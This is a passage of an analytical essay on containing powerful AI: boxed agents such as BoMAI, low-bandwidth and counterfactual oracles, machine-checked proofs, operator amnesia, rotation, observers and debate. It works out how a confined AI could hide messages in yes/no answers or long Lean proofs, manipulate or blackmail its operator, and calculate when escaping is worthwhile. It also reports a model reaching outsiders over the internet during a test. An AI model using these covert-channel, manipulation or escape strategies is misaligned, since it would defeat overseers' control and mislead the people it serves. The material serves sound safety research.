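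An agent with a goal that extends beyond the episode could provide the coordination. Selection across episodes could in principle provide it too, but slowly, because a developer who keeps one version out of 1,000 contributes at most 10 bits of information through that choice.

Staff could also bypass the limit themselves. An impatient researcher might ask for a long document four bits at a time and paste the pieces together. The form would still have sixteen boxes, but it would no longer limit the total amount of information taken out. A rule about answers therefore needs a matching rule about questions.

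Small effects can also add up even when the AI isn't sending a message. If the AI always favours the more expensive treatment because operators find it more impressive, 10,000 such answers could distort a hospital's spending. A habit like this takes only a few bits to describe, however many decisions it affects, so counting bits is a poor way to detect this kind of by-product.

Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, studied a stricter design, which he credits to Toby Ord. The AI can only answer yes or no, and its operators reset it after every answer. Häggström asked whether an AI with bad intentions could still smuggle out a dangerous message. He concluded that this might be possible in principle but is unclear in practice, partly because the AI would have to hide that it was answering dishonestly.

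Hiding a message in the answers would be difficult. Each fresh copy of the AI would have to work out which bit to send, perhaps from the date or the wording of the question. If the message has nothing to do with the questions, about half of its bits will contradict the true answers. Suppose the AI sends 1,000 bits this way and people check a random 1% of the answers. Each answer then has a 0.5% chance of exposing a falsehood, and the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The AI would do better to use only questions whose answers nobody can check. Those are often the questions for which people most want an AI, so forbidding them would make the AI less useful as well as limiting its chances to send a message. The resets also make more work for the researcher, who has to explain her project again before every question.

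### Choosing from a prepared list

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the low-bandwidth oracle, a design built around short answers. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions: that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants above all to escape, and that at least one possible output would eventually lead people to release it. The developers therefore restrict the oracle to choosing from a list, *L*, of permitted answers that contains no such output.

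People can make the list of permitted messages by writing out each one and considering what would follow from it. Or they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit everything shorter, which lets the oracle express much more. The second method depends on a number that nobody knows and that changes with the reader, since a single word can be dangerous to somebody who is waiting for it. People can't make up for this by reading every permitted message, because there are more than a million messages shorter than 20 bits, and reading them at ten seconds each would take almost 3,000 hours.

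Armstrong and O'Rourke give choosing a stock as an example. The list contains companies, the oracle names one, and people act on the answer. A week later, the oracle's reward is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen one. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

BoMAI's rewards are fixed before the researcher can act on what she has read, but the low-bandwidth oracle's episode stays open for a week while people use its answer. Events outside can therefore raise the oracle's reward, and only the list of permitted answers prevents it from exploiting them. If a developer put this oracle in BoMAI's sealed room but waited for the results of a drug trial before scoring it, the door would no longer separate its reward from outside events.

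Even a harmless-looking list leaves the oracle some influence, because an answer can make itself come true. If investors trust the oracle, naming a company may be what raises its price. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether the oracle gives it or stays silent:

argmax E[ R(o′) | no answer ] = argmax E[ R(o′) ]

Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the worst questions to be those where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely just by choosing it. The researcher's drug pairs present a related problem, because if she tests only the recommended pair, she has nothing to compare it with. For research projects in general, they suggest funding the recommended project and another picked at random, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. This makes the score more meaningful but doubles the number of projects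 to pay for.

Splitting a long answer among several oracles can defeat the limit. Suppose developers trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the rest, but some pairs of answers may be dangerous even if every answer in *L* is safe on its own. The procedure is sound if developers can confirm the first half and finish rewarding that oracle before they start the second oracle. If they can judge the halves only together, both oracles gain from completing a dangerous message that gets them released.

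In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) also proposed restricting outputs, as part of a protocol meant to delay harm from a superintelligent system while people benefited from it. He would permit only "safe questions", which a human could answer without the AI. For example, a scientist with two equally promising candidate cures for cancer, each needing three years to develop and test, could ask the AI which to try first. A group of experts could review each question beforehand, and simple programs with no power to release the AI would handle all contact with it.

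This is attractive because the AI can only choose between things people were prepared to do anyway. If exactly one of the two cures works, a scientist who guesses will lose three years half the time, so one correct bit saves a year and a half on average. If exactly one of 16 drug pairs works, a scientist who tests them in random order will have an average of 7.5 failures before finding it. At three months per test, 4 correct bits save almost two years on average.

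A few bits can be very valuable, but only after people have drawn up the list. The AI can't suggest a seventeenth pair, or point out that the tumour calls for a different approach altogether. One critic of Yampolskiy's proposal doubted that anyone could construct such questions outside trivial cases, and asked what would stop people from gradually relaxing the rules. The cancer example is a reasonably good answer to the first objection. The second seems more serious, since every good answer would give users another reason to ask for a longer list.

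### Free reading behind a restricted form

A form limits the operator channel only if it restricts what the operator sees. Suppose the researcher reads whatever the AI writes for two hours. A guard then takes her notes and printouts and lets her carry out only a form with one of sixteen boxes ticked. The form carries 4 bits, but at Landauer's rate of about 2 bits per second, she remembers about 14,400 more, and she can still describe the AI's plan to her colleagues.

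Information theory has a general rule for this, the data-processing inequality. If everything the AI communicates has to pass through one point, then

information reaching the world ≤ information passing that point

and nothing that people do afterwards can increase it. A screen that shows only one of sixteen answers is such a point. The form at the door isn't, because the researcher's memory goes round it. Unless something removes what she remembers, the restriction has to come before she reads.

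Confiscating the papers still stops long, exact texts that the researcher could not reproduce from memory, such as a 5,000-byte program or a persona file, but she leaves with the beliefs she has formed.

Restricting what the researcher sees on the screen has greater drawbacks than restricting what she takes out of the room. She can no longer object to one part of the plan and see a revision, or ask why the AI prefers a particular pair. She also has to score the answer without seeing the AI's argument for it. Wei Dai suggested in the 2019 discussion that developers could make BoMAI safer by limiting the number of exchanges and the length of answers. This compromise would leave less room for manipulative arguments and honest explanations alike.

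### Answers that a machine checks

For some questions, a program can check the answer without a person having to find it convincing. In the 2019 discussion, Cohen gave the example of a machine that would read the AI's text as a protein sequence, make the protein, measure some property of it and set the reward accordingly. A sequence of 100 amino acids, each one of the usual 20, carries about 432 bits. The machine would also turn that sequence into a physical substance inside the building, which Cohen remarked raises the question of leaks again.

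Mathematics is an easier case. Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people or AIs write proofs for a computer to check. It reduces the need for repeated checking by hand, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In a boxed version, people could write the statement they want proved, the AI would write a proof, and a checker inside the box would examine it. Only the verdict, accepted or not, would leave the box.

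This passes at most one bit, and the AI has less freedom than an oracle that answers yes or no. It can choose whether to supply a proof of a true statement, but a sound checker will reject anything it submits for a false one, however persuasive the AI is.

This restriction severely narrows what the AI can be used for. Nobody can express "this is a good research plan" as a theorem, and mathematicians can't learn from the verdict why a result is true. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) nevertheless treats reliable oracles for narrow fields such as mathematics as a worthwhile goal, but warns that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in them to manipulate the user.

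The statement being proved may itself be flawed. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would spot that mistake quickly, but other statements are much longer. Buzzard describes one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard library. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result, though the company had never claimed that it did. If an AI writes the statement, a person again has to be persuaded that it means what it should, and may have to read thousands of lines to decide.

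Bugs in the checker are another weakness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and that some people worried an AI asked for a proof might exploit a bug instead. Breitner had not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. In response, he built a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. This protects the accuracy of the verdict, but it doesn't limit how much other information a proof contains.

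### The size of a verified answer

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct.

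Experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis long before, as part of Mathlib, the standard library. It takes only a few lines, so the AI had no opportunity to substitute a different one. The verdict that the hypothesis is true is one bit, while the exported copy of the proof in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) occupies 7.7 gigabytes even after compression, or about 61.6 billion bits. At Landauer's 2 bits a second, memorising that many would take nearly 1,000 years.

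The mathematics determined many of those bits, but a second version shows how much freedom Claude had in choosing the rest. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of exactly the same statements in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Both versions passed Rubinstein's checks. Most of the first text was therefore unnecessary for correctness, and it would have passed whatever else those extra lines encoded.

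Even the short version of the proof could carry 76,000 bits if each line contained just one freely chosen bit. That is more than a person would remember from ten hours of conversation. An author could hide a message in a valid proof in many ways. If 100 lemmas (intermediate results) don't depend on one another, they can appear in any order, and the choice of order can encode about 525 bits. A program could rename every variable, delete the comments and sort the lemmas before anyone saw the proof, but it could not easily remove the author's choice among different valid arguments.

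A proof file can also contain code that affects the computer processing it, without persuading anyone. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine an earlier proof of 13 million lines, he ran the code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an inert export, so that malicious code in the original could not affect them. A boxed design would need the same precaution inside the box, and the checker would have to destroy the proof afterwards if only the verdict was to leave the box.

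Few mathematicians would accept that. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that the checks establish the result without explaining it, and quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean". By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems. It leaves thirteen steps as unproved hypotheses.

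Readers of such a guide are back in the researcher's position, because Lean has not checked the prose. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on a different result, which OpenAI had announced with both a written proof and a Lean proof. They found that the two did not correspond, so checking the Lean proof did not verify the written one. People who want to understand a verified answer may therefore have to learn from an AI's unverified explanation, which reaches them through the same channel that the checker was supposed to replace.

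## Forgetting, rotation and second observers

If the cancer researcher can read freely and question the AI, the developer gives up most control over what enters her mind. The developer can still make her forget the conversation, send her to a different AI next time, or have someone else in the room challenge what she hears. If she remembered nothing, only the 4 bits on the sixteen-box form she carries past the guard would leave the room.

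### The amnesia chamber

In the May 2019 draft of BoMAI, Cohen and colleagues added an antechamber that the operator passed through before returning to the outside world. There, with a set probability, she had to take a drug causing retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before the dose. She would then leave without any memory of the episode.

Cohen and colleagues needed a draw that nobody could predict, because its purpose was to slow down the wrong kind of world-model. A developer who wanted to protect the world from whatever the operator had learned would drug every operator instead. The dangerous memory model treats reward as the number stored in the computer's memory long after the visit. To predict a reward during the episode, it has to simulate what the operator will do later, which depends on whether she remembers anything. But the result of the draw is available only after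 the episode's last reward, so the model has to simulate one outcome and, if that turns out to be wrong, go back and simulate the other. A model that predicts the score she types doesn't have to simulate anything that happens after she leaves until the result is available.

Let *p* be the probability that the draw makes her forget, and θ the probability that the memory model guesses she will. A wrong guess costs c₁ extra computing steps if she forgets and c₂ if she remembers. The average waste per episode is

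c₁ × p × (1 − θ) + c₂ × (1 − p) × θ

The memory model wastes the least by always making the same guess, in which case the waste is the smaller of c₁ × p and c₂ × (1 − p). This can fall to zero if p is 0 or 1, so drugging everybody would defeat the purpose. If c₁ and c₂ are equal, the waste is greatest when p is 1/2.

The draft's prior multiplied a model's weight by β, a number below 1, for every computing step that the model needed per episode. Suppose a wrong guess costs 1,000 steps and the draw is a coin toss. The memory model then needs 500 more steps per episode, and if β is 0.9, its weight falls by a factor of almost 10²³. (These numbers are invented.)

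The argument assumes that simulating a future that never happens wastes at least some effort. One participant in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* doubted this. An AI has to understand the operator's mind to predict her scores, and simulating her life after the visit might help with that even if the draw went the other way. Cohen replied that some of the work could be useful, as long as not all of it was. He would have liked to prove that some of it is wasted, but could not find a way to formalise the claim. The participant suspected the claim was not true in general, because one can imagine a fractal world in which every detail of one possible future turns up later inside another.

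In the 2020 version, Cohen and colleagues replaced the chamber with a memory penalty, which served the same purpose without drugging anyone and made the assumption about wasted computation unnecessary. The change has a drawback that the theorem doesn't cover. Every visitor now remembers what BoMAI told them, whereas the draft's coin toss would have left half of them with no memory of it.

### Amnesia by choice

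The draft also suggests using amnesia as a defence against blackmail. BoMAI can threaten only harm that the operator would set off herself after leaving. Cohen and colleagues therefore wondered whether developers should always offer her amnesia when she leaves, so that she could be sure she would not cause the threatened harm by accident, "like a hero in a Greek tragedy".

This would help prevent harm she might cause unknowingly. If she forgets all her new ideas, she doesn't need to know which one is dangerous. An operator who is confident of this also has little reason to enter a perfect score under pressure.

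Voluntary amnesia is much less effective against influence that the operator welcomes. A frightened operator will take the drug, but one who has just had the most exciting conversation of her career will want to remember it. The devoted operator Wei Dai described would refuse the drug without any prompting from BoMAI, which gains nothing from her choice. The developer could let a colleague decide for the operator, but the colleague could only decide well by knowing what she had heard.

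She would also lose the plan she came for, unless she kept the printout. Keeping it might be a reasonable compromise, because she could read the plan the next morning without remembering the two hours of answers that had made it seem convincing. But BoMAI would still have chosen the text to win her approval, and the plan could still contain an error she had missed the first time.

### Which memories a drug can remove

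Drugs are good at preventing new memories but poor at erasing existing ones. Midazolam, a sedative often given before operations, lets a person talk with the staff and later remember none of it. Scopolamine has a similar effect. Both cause anterograde amnesia, which affects memory of what happens after the dose but does not reliably remove what a person learned before it. In some experiments with related sedatives, volunteers remembered material from just before the dose slightly better than usual, probably because they retained less afterwards to interfere with it.

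The chamber needed a way to erase the operator's memory of a conversation after it had happened. Electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression, can remove memories from the weeks or months before it, but the losses are patchy and the treatment involves a general anaesthetic and a seizure. *Propofol-induced deep sedation reduces emotional episodic memory reconsolidation in humans* (Galarza Vallejo et al., 2019) reports a narrower effect from an anaesthetic alone: people who recalled an upsetting story just before sedation remembered its emotional part less well a day later. That is much less than erasing a two-hour conversation. Researchers have disrupted weeks-old memories in rats by injecting drugs into the brain, but doctors have no comparable drug for people.

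A developer could instead give the researcher midazolam before the visit. But she would then judge a cancer plan while sedated, which would make her scores less useful and might make her easier to mislead. Sedation would also undermine the draft's argument about computation, because her drowsy replies would reveal during the episode that she was going to forget, so the memory model could simulate the right future the first time.

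### Feelings that outlast their cause

Even a drug that erased every fact about the visit might leave some of the visit's effects. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010, *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*) studied patients with severe amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming lasting memories of events. The patients watched sad film clips and, in a second experiment, happy ones. They soon forgot most of what they had seen but kept feeling sad or happy well after that.

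The experiment concerned moods over a fairly short time, but an operator's attitude to an AI matters over weeks. An older study, *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?* (Johnson, Kim and Risse, 1985), comes closer to that timescale. The researchers showed patients with another form of severe amnesia photographs of two men, along with life stories that made one man admirable and the other unpleasant. Twenty days later the patients could recall almost nothing of the stories, yet about 78% preferred the admirable man.

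A choice can also change people's attitudes after they have forgotten making it. In *Do amnesics exhibit cognitive dissonance reduction?* (Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues, 2001), amnesic patients chose between art prints they liked about equally. Like people with normal memories, they then rated the prints they had chosen higher than before and the ones they had rejected lower, although they had little memory of choosing. The researcher commits herself in a similar way each time she gives BoMAI's answer a high score.

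These patients had brain damage that prevented memories from forming properly, whereas the chamber's drug was supposed to erase memories that had already formed. The drug might also weaken the emotional learning that the patients kept. But after these studies, it is unsafe to assume that forgetting a conversation removes the attitudes it produced.

Amnesia would probably help most against the scenario that worried Dai, in which the operator spreads a harmful but persuasive idea, because she can't pass on an argument she has forgotten. It would help less if she returned next month with an unexplained fondness for the AI and scored it generously. That fondness might even be harder to correct than an ordinary belief, because her colleagues would have no specific argument to refute.

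### Sending operators to a different AI

Under rotation, the operator keeps her memory, but the developer runs several AIs and never sends her back to the one she has just seen. No AI therefore benefits from the gratitude or loyalty it created. This is the human counterpart of the environment swapping that Krueger and colleagues tested on simple learners.

In the gratitude example, a favour benefits the AI only if the operator returns to the same version more than 40% of the time. With three competing versions and random assignment, she returns to the same one a third of the time, so each favour leaves the AI about 0.03 worse off on average. A fixed order is stricter, because her next visit is never to the AI that did the favour. Neither arrangement helps if the rooms run copies of one model instead of competing versions.

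Rotation works against cross-episode selection only to the extent that an AI's effects on an operator stay with that operator. If the researcher tells a colleague that the AI in the first room is wonderful, and the colleague goes there next, the first AI still benefits. To prevent this, the developer would have to assign whole laboratories to rooms or keep operators from discussing their visits, which would be difficult if they were working on the same tumour.

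Rotation has no effect on an agent with a beyond-episode goal that concerns the outside world. An AI whose goal is for its cancer treatment to succeed doesn't need the researcher to come back. Several AIs with similar training might also push her in the same direction, shifting her opinions about as far as if she had kept visiting one of them.

A stricter rule would let each operator visit only once. This would prevent the effects of repeated visits from accumulating in one person, but the developer would need many more operators, and each would leave with some effect of her visit. If 100 people each visited once, several could become devoted to the AI, rather than at most one if the same person made all 100 visits.

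The rule would also remove a safeguard Cohen relied on. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, he imagined sending an eminent cancer researcher to ask BoMAI for a proposal. If the proposal failed in the laboratory, she would go back knowing more about what doesn't work. He expected a correct idea to appear after enough rounds, because BoMAI would have to satisfy an increasingly well-trained judge. Both amnesia and single visits would make every judge a beginner, although written reports of failed experiments could preserve some of what earlier judges learned.

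### An observer in the other half of the room

Cohen suggested dividing the room in half to deal with hypnosis or anything like it. One operator talks with BoMAI while a second person, the observer, watches for signs that something is wrong, including any attempt by the operator to communicate with the observer. The observer's only power is to end the episode. In another comment, Cohen instead had the observer set all the episode's rewards to zero if she sees anything suspicious.

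This difference affects whether manipulation increases the agent's reward. Suppose an episode has 40 steps, and each step earns 0.7 for an honest answer or 1 for manipulation. Honesty earns 28 in total. If the observer can only end the episode and does so at step 30, BoMAI keeps 30, more than it would have earned honestly. If she can cancel all of the episode's reward, manipulation earns 40 × (1 − *d*) on average, where *d* is the probability that she notices. Manipulation then earns more than honesty only if *d* is below 30%.

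An observer is most useful against manipulation that has visible signs. She might notice that the researcher has stopped asking questions, looks frightened, or is typing perfect scores without reading. She is much less useful against the persuasion Dai had in mind, because a researcher absorbed by a harmful idea can look exactly like one absorbed by a good idea.

To tell them apart, the observer would have to read the screen, which would expose her to the same text. BoMAI would find it harder to tailor its answers to two people, though, especially if only one of them replied. If she doesn't read the screen, she has to judge by the operator's behaviour, and BoMAI has an incentive to choose manipulation that leaves that behaviour looking normal. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, filtering out one kind of deception left the model with a subtler kind, and something similar might happen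 here.

The observer also goes home after the visit, so the design adds a person to the operator channel. But she is less directly connected to the AI, and she could later compare her memory of the visit with the operator's. If the operator reports a calm discussion of drug doses and the observer remembers an hour of tears, the developers learn that the accounts conflict before anyone orders the drugs.

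### Two AIs and one judge

Another way to help the operator is to give the AI an opponent. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue in front of a human judge, who picks the winner. They hoped that exposing a misleading argument would be easier than making one succeed.

The BoMAI draft contains a slower version. After finding that a convincing answer was wrong, a team of operators returns for a new proposal, then uses the next episode to ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail. Dai pointed out that the criticism would also be an answer chosen to sound good, so the team would need a reply to the criticism, then a reply to that, and so on. If every statement has three plausible replies, following them all through five rounds takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 visits. In a debate, the two AIs do this searching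 and show the judge only the line of argument that matters.

Cohen first imagined two copies of BoMAI, with the second receiving one minus the first's reward. Dai objected that each would have to simulate the other, which is impossible. Cohen agreed and suggested instead that each plan as though its opponent would always make the most inconvenient reply, as a chess program does.

Cohen thought that without a box, either debater would have a reason to get the operator to create another AI, which would take over the world, replace the operator and declare that debater the winner. Dai proposed putting the debaters and the judge behind a door that ends the episode when it opens. As with BoMAI, this stops the debaters from gaining reward through the outside world. At the time, Cohen still thought he would need the amnesia chamber to prove such a debate safe.

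The box doesn't protect the judge during the debate. Dai asked what the judge should do if AI A, which is about to lose, warns her that AI B is taking control of her mind and that she must stop reading B's messages. Reading on is dangerous if the warning is true, but if it is false and she stops, A has silenced a better argument. She can ask A to explain, but the explanation may also be manipulative, and asking B to respond means taking the risk A warned her about.

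Cohen suggested that the judge stop reading B whenever A asks, and give A a 25% chance of victory. Dai replied that B could then manipulate the judge and still win 75% of the time, even if A caught it. Adjusting the percentage doesn't solve this. If A wins with probability *x* after a warning, a losing debater gets *x* by raising a false alarm, and a manipulator gets 1 − *x* after a true one. These add up to 1, so changing *x* to discourage one kind of cheating increases the reward for the other.

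Cohen's better answer was to make A show what was wrong with B's messages while the judge kept reading both. This works if exposing manipulation is easier than carrying it out. Dai compared the judge to a computer with a bug that lets a single malicious message take control. If people have weaknesses like that, A's explanation would come too late. Dai could not find an argument against this possibility in the debate proposal, and Cohen said he did not have much to add.

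*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for the hopeful view. People who judged debates about a text they could not read answered 88% of the questions correctly, compared with 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate. But the questions tested reading comprehension, and the debaters were language models of that time, so we can infer little from the result about whether a much more capable AI could find the human equivalent of Dai's software bug.

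Cohen noted that a debate might also make operators less likely to become devoted to one AI, because a powerful opponent has a reason to prevent it. The opponent has no such reason if the influence doesn't affect who wins. For example, both AIs could leave the judge with the impression that AIs in general are wise and trustworthy, and neither would gain by correcting it.

### When a stubborn operator makes the walls matter more

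One participant in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* argued that protecting the operator could make the whole design more dangerous. On this view, BoMAI has no reason to attempt anything harder as long as it can get a perfect score by manipulating her. If the developers send in someone who is hard to manipulate and reluctant to give perfect scores, another route may become the easiest, such as using the computer's own circuits to move matter outside the room. The participant thought nothing in the proposal mattered much for safety except having an operator who was easy to manipulate.

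Cohen disagreed about the source of the safety, arguing that BoMAI lacks goals in the outside world because the box is secure, not because its operator is weak. He accepted that if the box was not secure, the participant's conclusion followed and the setup was unsafe. He also doubted that promising BoMAI a high reward for completing a few required steps would make the setup safe in that case.

We can state the disagreement as an inequality. Let *v* be the average score per step that BoMAI can get by the best means inside the room, *q* the probability that an attempt to get out succeeds and brings a perfect score, and *f* the average score if the attempt fails. The attempt is worthwhile if

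q + (1 − q) × f > v

If failure leaves BoMAI with nothing, *f* is 0 and an attempt is worthwhile only if *q* is greater than *v*. With an easily manipulated operator and a *v* of 0.99, escape would have to be 99% reliable. If an operator who is harder to manipulate lowers *v* to 0.6, then 60% is enough, as the participant feared. But if the box is secure, *q* is 0 and the left side is just *f*. Since *f* can't exceed *v*, making the operator harder to manipulate does no harm.

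The inequality also shows that the safety valve is less reliable than it sounds, and that leaving operators easy to manipulate is a poor substitute for a good wall. If BoMAI can try to get out unnoticed without neglecting the conversation, failure doesn't lower its reward, so *f* equals *v*. Any chance of success then makes the attempt worthwhile unless *v* is exactly 1. A weak operator who gives a reward of 0.99 doesn't prevent such an attempt.

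The objection is more serious for systems that aren't confined to a room like BoMAI's. During the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 could reach outsiders over the internet, and it tried to use them. A developer should therefore check the other routes before making the legitimate one harder.

The kind of toughness also matters. An observer or a rival debater can make dishonest answers less profitable without lowering the score for honest ones. If honest work reliably earns 0.95, then *v* is at least 0.95 however well the operator resists manipulation. Amnesia after the visit doesn't lower *v*, because the operator has already given the last score. The problem is worst when the question is so hard that BoMAI has no good honest answer. A strict operator will then give everything it offers a low score, so BoMAI has the most to gain from a way out of the room.

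## Removing the agent's reason to influence people

Amnesia, rotation and observers all restrict the operator or add people around her. A developer can instead change what the agent is rewarded for, or which effects of its answers it takes into account, and leave the operator free to read, remember and return. Several of these designs address a problem that arises when developers score an AI on predictions that people read before the outcome is known. BoMAI avoids this problem because its rewards are final before anything happens outside the box.

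### Predictions that come true because people read them

In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a start-up is building a machine to answer everyone's questions about the future. An intern points out that it can't be a passive observer, because stocks will rise if it says they will. Several predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine has to choose among them. The inventor suggests choosing at random. The intern objects that the choice could decide the fate of nations, and wants to teach the machine human values instead.

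When several predictions would each come true if announced, an AI that seeks accuracy might make a worse choice among them than a random one, because some futures are easier to predict than others. Suppose the cancer researcher asks how likely her laboratory is to be working on the two drugs in a year's time. If the AI answers 60%, she carries on and the chance is 60%. If it answers 1%, she loses heart and the chance falls to 1%. When the answer and the true chance are both *q*, the expected squared error is q × (1 − q). That is 0.24 for the first answer and about 0.01 for the second, so an AI rewarded for small errors would do better to answer 1% and discourage her.

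Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the general problem a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it is about. They considered a developer who publishes a model, watches how people react, fits a new model to the results, and repeats the process. They proved that the models settle down to a single stable one if

ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, β how strongly the data affect the slope of the error function, and γ how sharply that function curves. For squared error, γ / β is 1, so the outcome has to move less than the prediction does.

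An example from Armstrong and O'Rourke meets this condition. A fictional company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a prediction, plus 60% of whatever profit the AI publicly predicts. If the company would have made 6 and the AI predicts 6, the company makes 7.8. If a developer retrains the AI on that result, it predicts 7.8 and the company makes 8.88. Retraining continues until the prediction and the actual profit both reach 10.5. The AI is then perfectly accurate, and the profit is 75% higher than it would have been without a prediction, although nobody rewarded the AI for raising it.

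Retraining of this kind always treats the latest data as given. The AI that discourages the researcher is more worrying, because it picks its answer to suit the world that the answer will create.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes the reward for this kind of steering. Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits which answers the AI can give, but this one can give answers of any length. It works as follows:

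1. People ask about a quantity *F* that a machine can measure later, such as the number of tumour samples that shrink in a trial.
2. The oracle commits itself to an answer, *o*.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer, which it does with a small probability *p*. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people see the answer.
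5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, scores the answer against it and ends the episode.

The score has to follow a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle expects the best score when it reports its true expectation. Minus the squared error is one such rule, and it gives

expected reward = −p × [ variance of F if unread + (mean of F if unread − o)² ]

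The oracle can't affect the mean or the variance, because in these episodes nobody knows what it answered. Its best answer is therefore the mean of *F* in a world where nobody reads the answer.

Suppose the developer hides 1% of answers, and the researcher asks how many of 50 tumour samples will shrink. Without advice, she would run the trial and see about 20 shrink, with a standard deviation of 5. The AI could answer 20. Or it could describe the drugs so alarmingly that she cancels the trial, and predict zero, which then comes true. The expected rewards are:

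| Answer | Ordinary predictor, always read and scored | Oracle when read (99%) | Oracle when unread (1%) | Oracle's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −25 | 0 | −25 | −0.25 |
| 0, with an alarming warning | 0 | 0 | −425 | −4.25 |

The ordinary predictor gains by frightening the operator, but the counterfactual oracle doesn't, because it is scored only on episodes in which nobody reads its prediction. In those episodes, the trial goes ahead and shows that the prediction was false.

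Changing the 1% to another share would multiply both averages by the same factor, so the honest answer would still have the higher average. But the share affects how fast an oracle can learn from its scores. At 1%, about ten answers in a thousand are scored, and there is a 37% chance that none of the first hundred are.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using the 70% and 60% rule. Its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read its predictions. Even if every unread prediction is exactly right, the average squared error on the published ones stays at about 19.

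Whether that matters depends on the question. An investor wants to know what the profit will be, but someone asking about a danger wants to know what will happen if nobody acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a good answer about future risks should lead people to prevent what it predicts. It also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the model the AI plans with. People then don't have to throw away any real answers, but they depend on that model being right about a world in which nobody reads the answers.

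The main limit on the oracle's usefulness is which questions people can ask it. They must be able to specify *F* exactly and measure it automatically after an erasure. Asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment in the episodes where the answer stays hidden. The researcher's original request, for a research plan, doesn't qualify, because people can't carry out the plan without reading it.

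She also can't put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because she would have a 99% chance of reading the second answer. If the first oracle expected this, it would predict the world in which she had read that answer, and she would lose the protection.

Within these limits, the design removes the incentive to influence readers, as long as nobody can tamper with the automatic scoring. People still read 99% of the answers and act on them, so the answers still influence people as a by-product. For example, a true forecast of a bank failure could start a panic. But the oracle doesn't need anyone's approval, so nothing favours convincing answers. That removes the link between high scores and lasting effects that worried Wei Dai.

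### Scoring the operator's own prediction

Cohen's original idea for BoMAI also used a scored prediction, but the operator made it. He described this under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* in reply to Paul Christiano's complaint that operators would get answers that only look good. The operator asks her question and reads the AI's answer. Before leaving the room, she receives a randomly chosen prediction task, such as whether a certain compound will suppress a certain gene, and writes down her prediction. Someone later scores it against what happened, and the score becomes the AI's reward. A convincing falsehood therefore lowers the AI's reward if it makes her prediction less accurate.

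Because the reward arrives after the operator has gone home, the AI would normally have a reason to make the prediction it gave her come true. Cohen's solution was to allow the AI only world-models that can't use its answer when working out the true outcome. The AI would then plan as though its answer had no effect on the outcome. That assumption is false if her laboratory acts on the answer before the grading, but more experience couldn't correct it, because the developers would have left out every model that includes the effect.

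Cohen saw two ways the AI might give useless answers. Most compounds don't work, and the AI wouldn't know which one the operator would face, so it might tell her to predict failure every time. If one compound in 20 works, that prediction is right 95% of the time. Cohen thought a better scoring rule would fix this. The AI might also ignore her question about cancer and teach her economics, if she had more to learn there and some of the random tasks were about it. To prevent that, he suggested choosing tasks related to her question.

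He dropped the idea from the paper because it still needed the box and the rest of the setup, and an ordinary reward was simpler. He also said he didn't have much confidence in it. The developer would have to specify a range of tasks that tests what the operator needs to know. The operator would still leave with new beliefs, and the score would give the AI no reason to make the untested ones accurate, including her opinion of the AI.

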